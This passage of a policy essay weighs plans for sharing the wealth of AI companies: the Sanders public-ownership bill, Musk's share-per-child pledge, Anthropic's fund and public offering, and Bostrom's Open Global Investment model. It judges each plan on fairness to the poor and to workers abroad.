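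The bill would give the government votes and seats on company boards as well as money. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would then control companies it had every reason not to let fail. A contractualist should take this seriously, because a government that directed the most capable AI systems could also use them against its critics. But leaving the votes where they are keeps that power with a few founders. Sanders could answer part of the objection by letting citizens elect the seven commissioners, or by limiting the fund's votes to a few matters, such as safety and mergers.

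President Trump has also discussed government stakes in AI companies, though IANS reports that nobody had published any details by July. His interest suggests that public ownership has supporters in both parties. But a president who negotiates privately with each company could ask for favours in return, so a law that treats all the companies alike is easier to justify.

Workers abroad, not investors, have the most to complain about in the Sanders bill. If the companies took their training data from the public, as Sanders thinks, they took it from a translator in Nairobi as much as from one in Vermont. The Nairobi translator may also lose her work, and the bill gives her nothing. Reserving a fixed share of every dividend for people abroad would answer her complaint. A share of one tenth would reduce each American's $2,190 by only $219.

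### Cash or ownership

On Trammell and Ho's scale of control over capital, the Anthropic fund and the OpenAI Foundation belong at the bottom, with philanthropy. OpenAI's offer and the Sanders bill rank higher because they would create sovereign wealth funds. Musk's promise ranks higher still because each child would own a share directly, which makes it a very small version of universal basic capital.

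The ranking is based on the form of ownership and not the amount, so it places Musk's plan too high. One vote among billions gives a child no influence on SpaceX, and a single share won't support anyone. Children born the year after would get nothing, which is hard to justify to them because they will spend their whole lives in the economy that AI produces. A grant at every birth, invested in many AI companies and locked until adulthood, would be real basic capital.

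Votes can carry almost no power in larger plans too. The shares in Anthropic's fund carry no votes, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when an outsider receives them. If the fund gave them away, each US resident would get about two and a half shares. But the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the trust chooses most of the directors, so the new shareholders couldn't choose the board. The same arrangement would limit a government that owned half of Anthropic, so the board seats in the Sanders bill matter more than they seem to.

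Above universal basic capital, Trammell and Ho add one more form, in which citizens own particular machines and can switch them off. This would give workers back something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to show what complete control would involve, and say it could be very dangerous if done badly.

People who receive cash can buy shares with it, so a plan that gives them ownership instead needs further justification. Trammell and Ho suggest three reasons. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Spreading ownership may protect everybody from a few very powerful owners, so each person's shares also benefit their neighbours. And a large public fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, especially in private companies that don't accept small investors.

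Another reason is that AI shares pay most when AI takes people's jobs. Suppose a worker has an even chance of earning $40,000 if AI disappoints or $20,000 if it succeeds. She can have $1,000 in cash, or shares that will be worth $2,000 if AI succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. If welfare is logarithmic in income, the shares are as good to her as about $1,300 in cash, because they pay when she is poor. Shares work best as insurance if they cover chip makers and data centres as well as AI developers, in case those companies earn the profits, and a stake in one developer is much less reliable.

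The argument doesn't apply to someone who is already destitute. If the poorest billion people shared Anthropic's $70.3 billion, each would get $70, or about five weeks' income for a person living on $2 a day. Someone that poor can't wait until it's clear how AI turns out, and should be able to choose cash. The fund would have to sell gradually, though, because it holds three quarters as many shares as the 1.127 billion that Anthropic (2026) sold in its public offering.

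### Letting the world invest

Bostrom's 2025 Open Global Investment model would let people in every country buy shares in the companies developing advanced AI, instead of giving them shares. The companies would continue to operate under rules set by a government, but with better corporate governance and safeguards against expropriation. Bostrom considers the model imperfect but more practical than an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, partly because it could begin with existing companies.

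Anthropic's public offering was a step in this direction. Until November, ordinary people could hardly buy its shares. An investor in Kenya now has the same economic rights in each share as one in California, and doesn't depend on American voters to keep sending money. This is the main advantage over a US wealth fund, because Congress could restrict or cut the fund's dividends at any time.

But someone who buys a share at the market price has only exchanged money for something worth the same. If investors already expect AI to succeed, the price includes most of the gain, and a new owner will do well only if things go better than expected. People who owned shares earlier gain the most. Open investment therefore spreads unexpected future gains and losses more widely, but does little to share the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic is already worth.

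It also leaves out anyone without savings. For a person living on $2 a day, a single Anthropic share costs six weeks' income, and buying one would be reckless. Such a person could reasonably reject a plan that offered only the right to invest, because that right is worth nothing to them.

The safeguards against expropriation would also rule out a transfer like the one Sanders wants, at least after investors had bought in. If companies instead gave a large block of shares to a trust for people who can't afford any, and only then opened the rest to investors everywhere, the same legal protection would cover the poorest owners as well as the richest.
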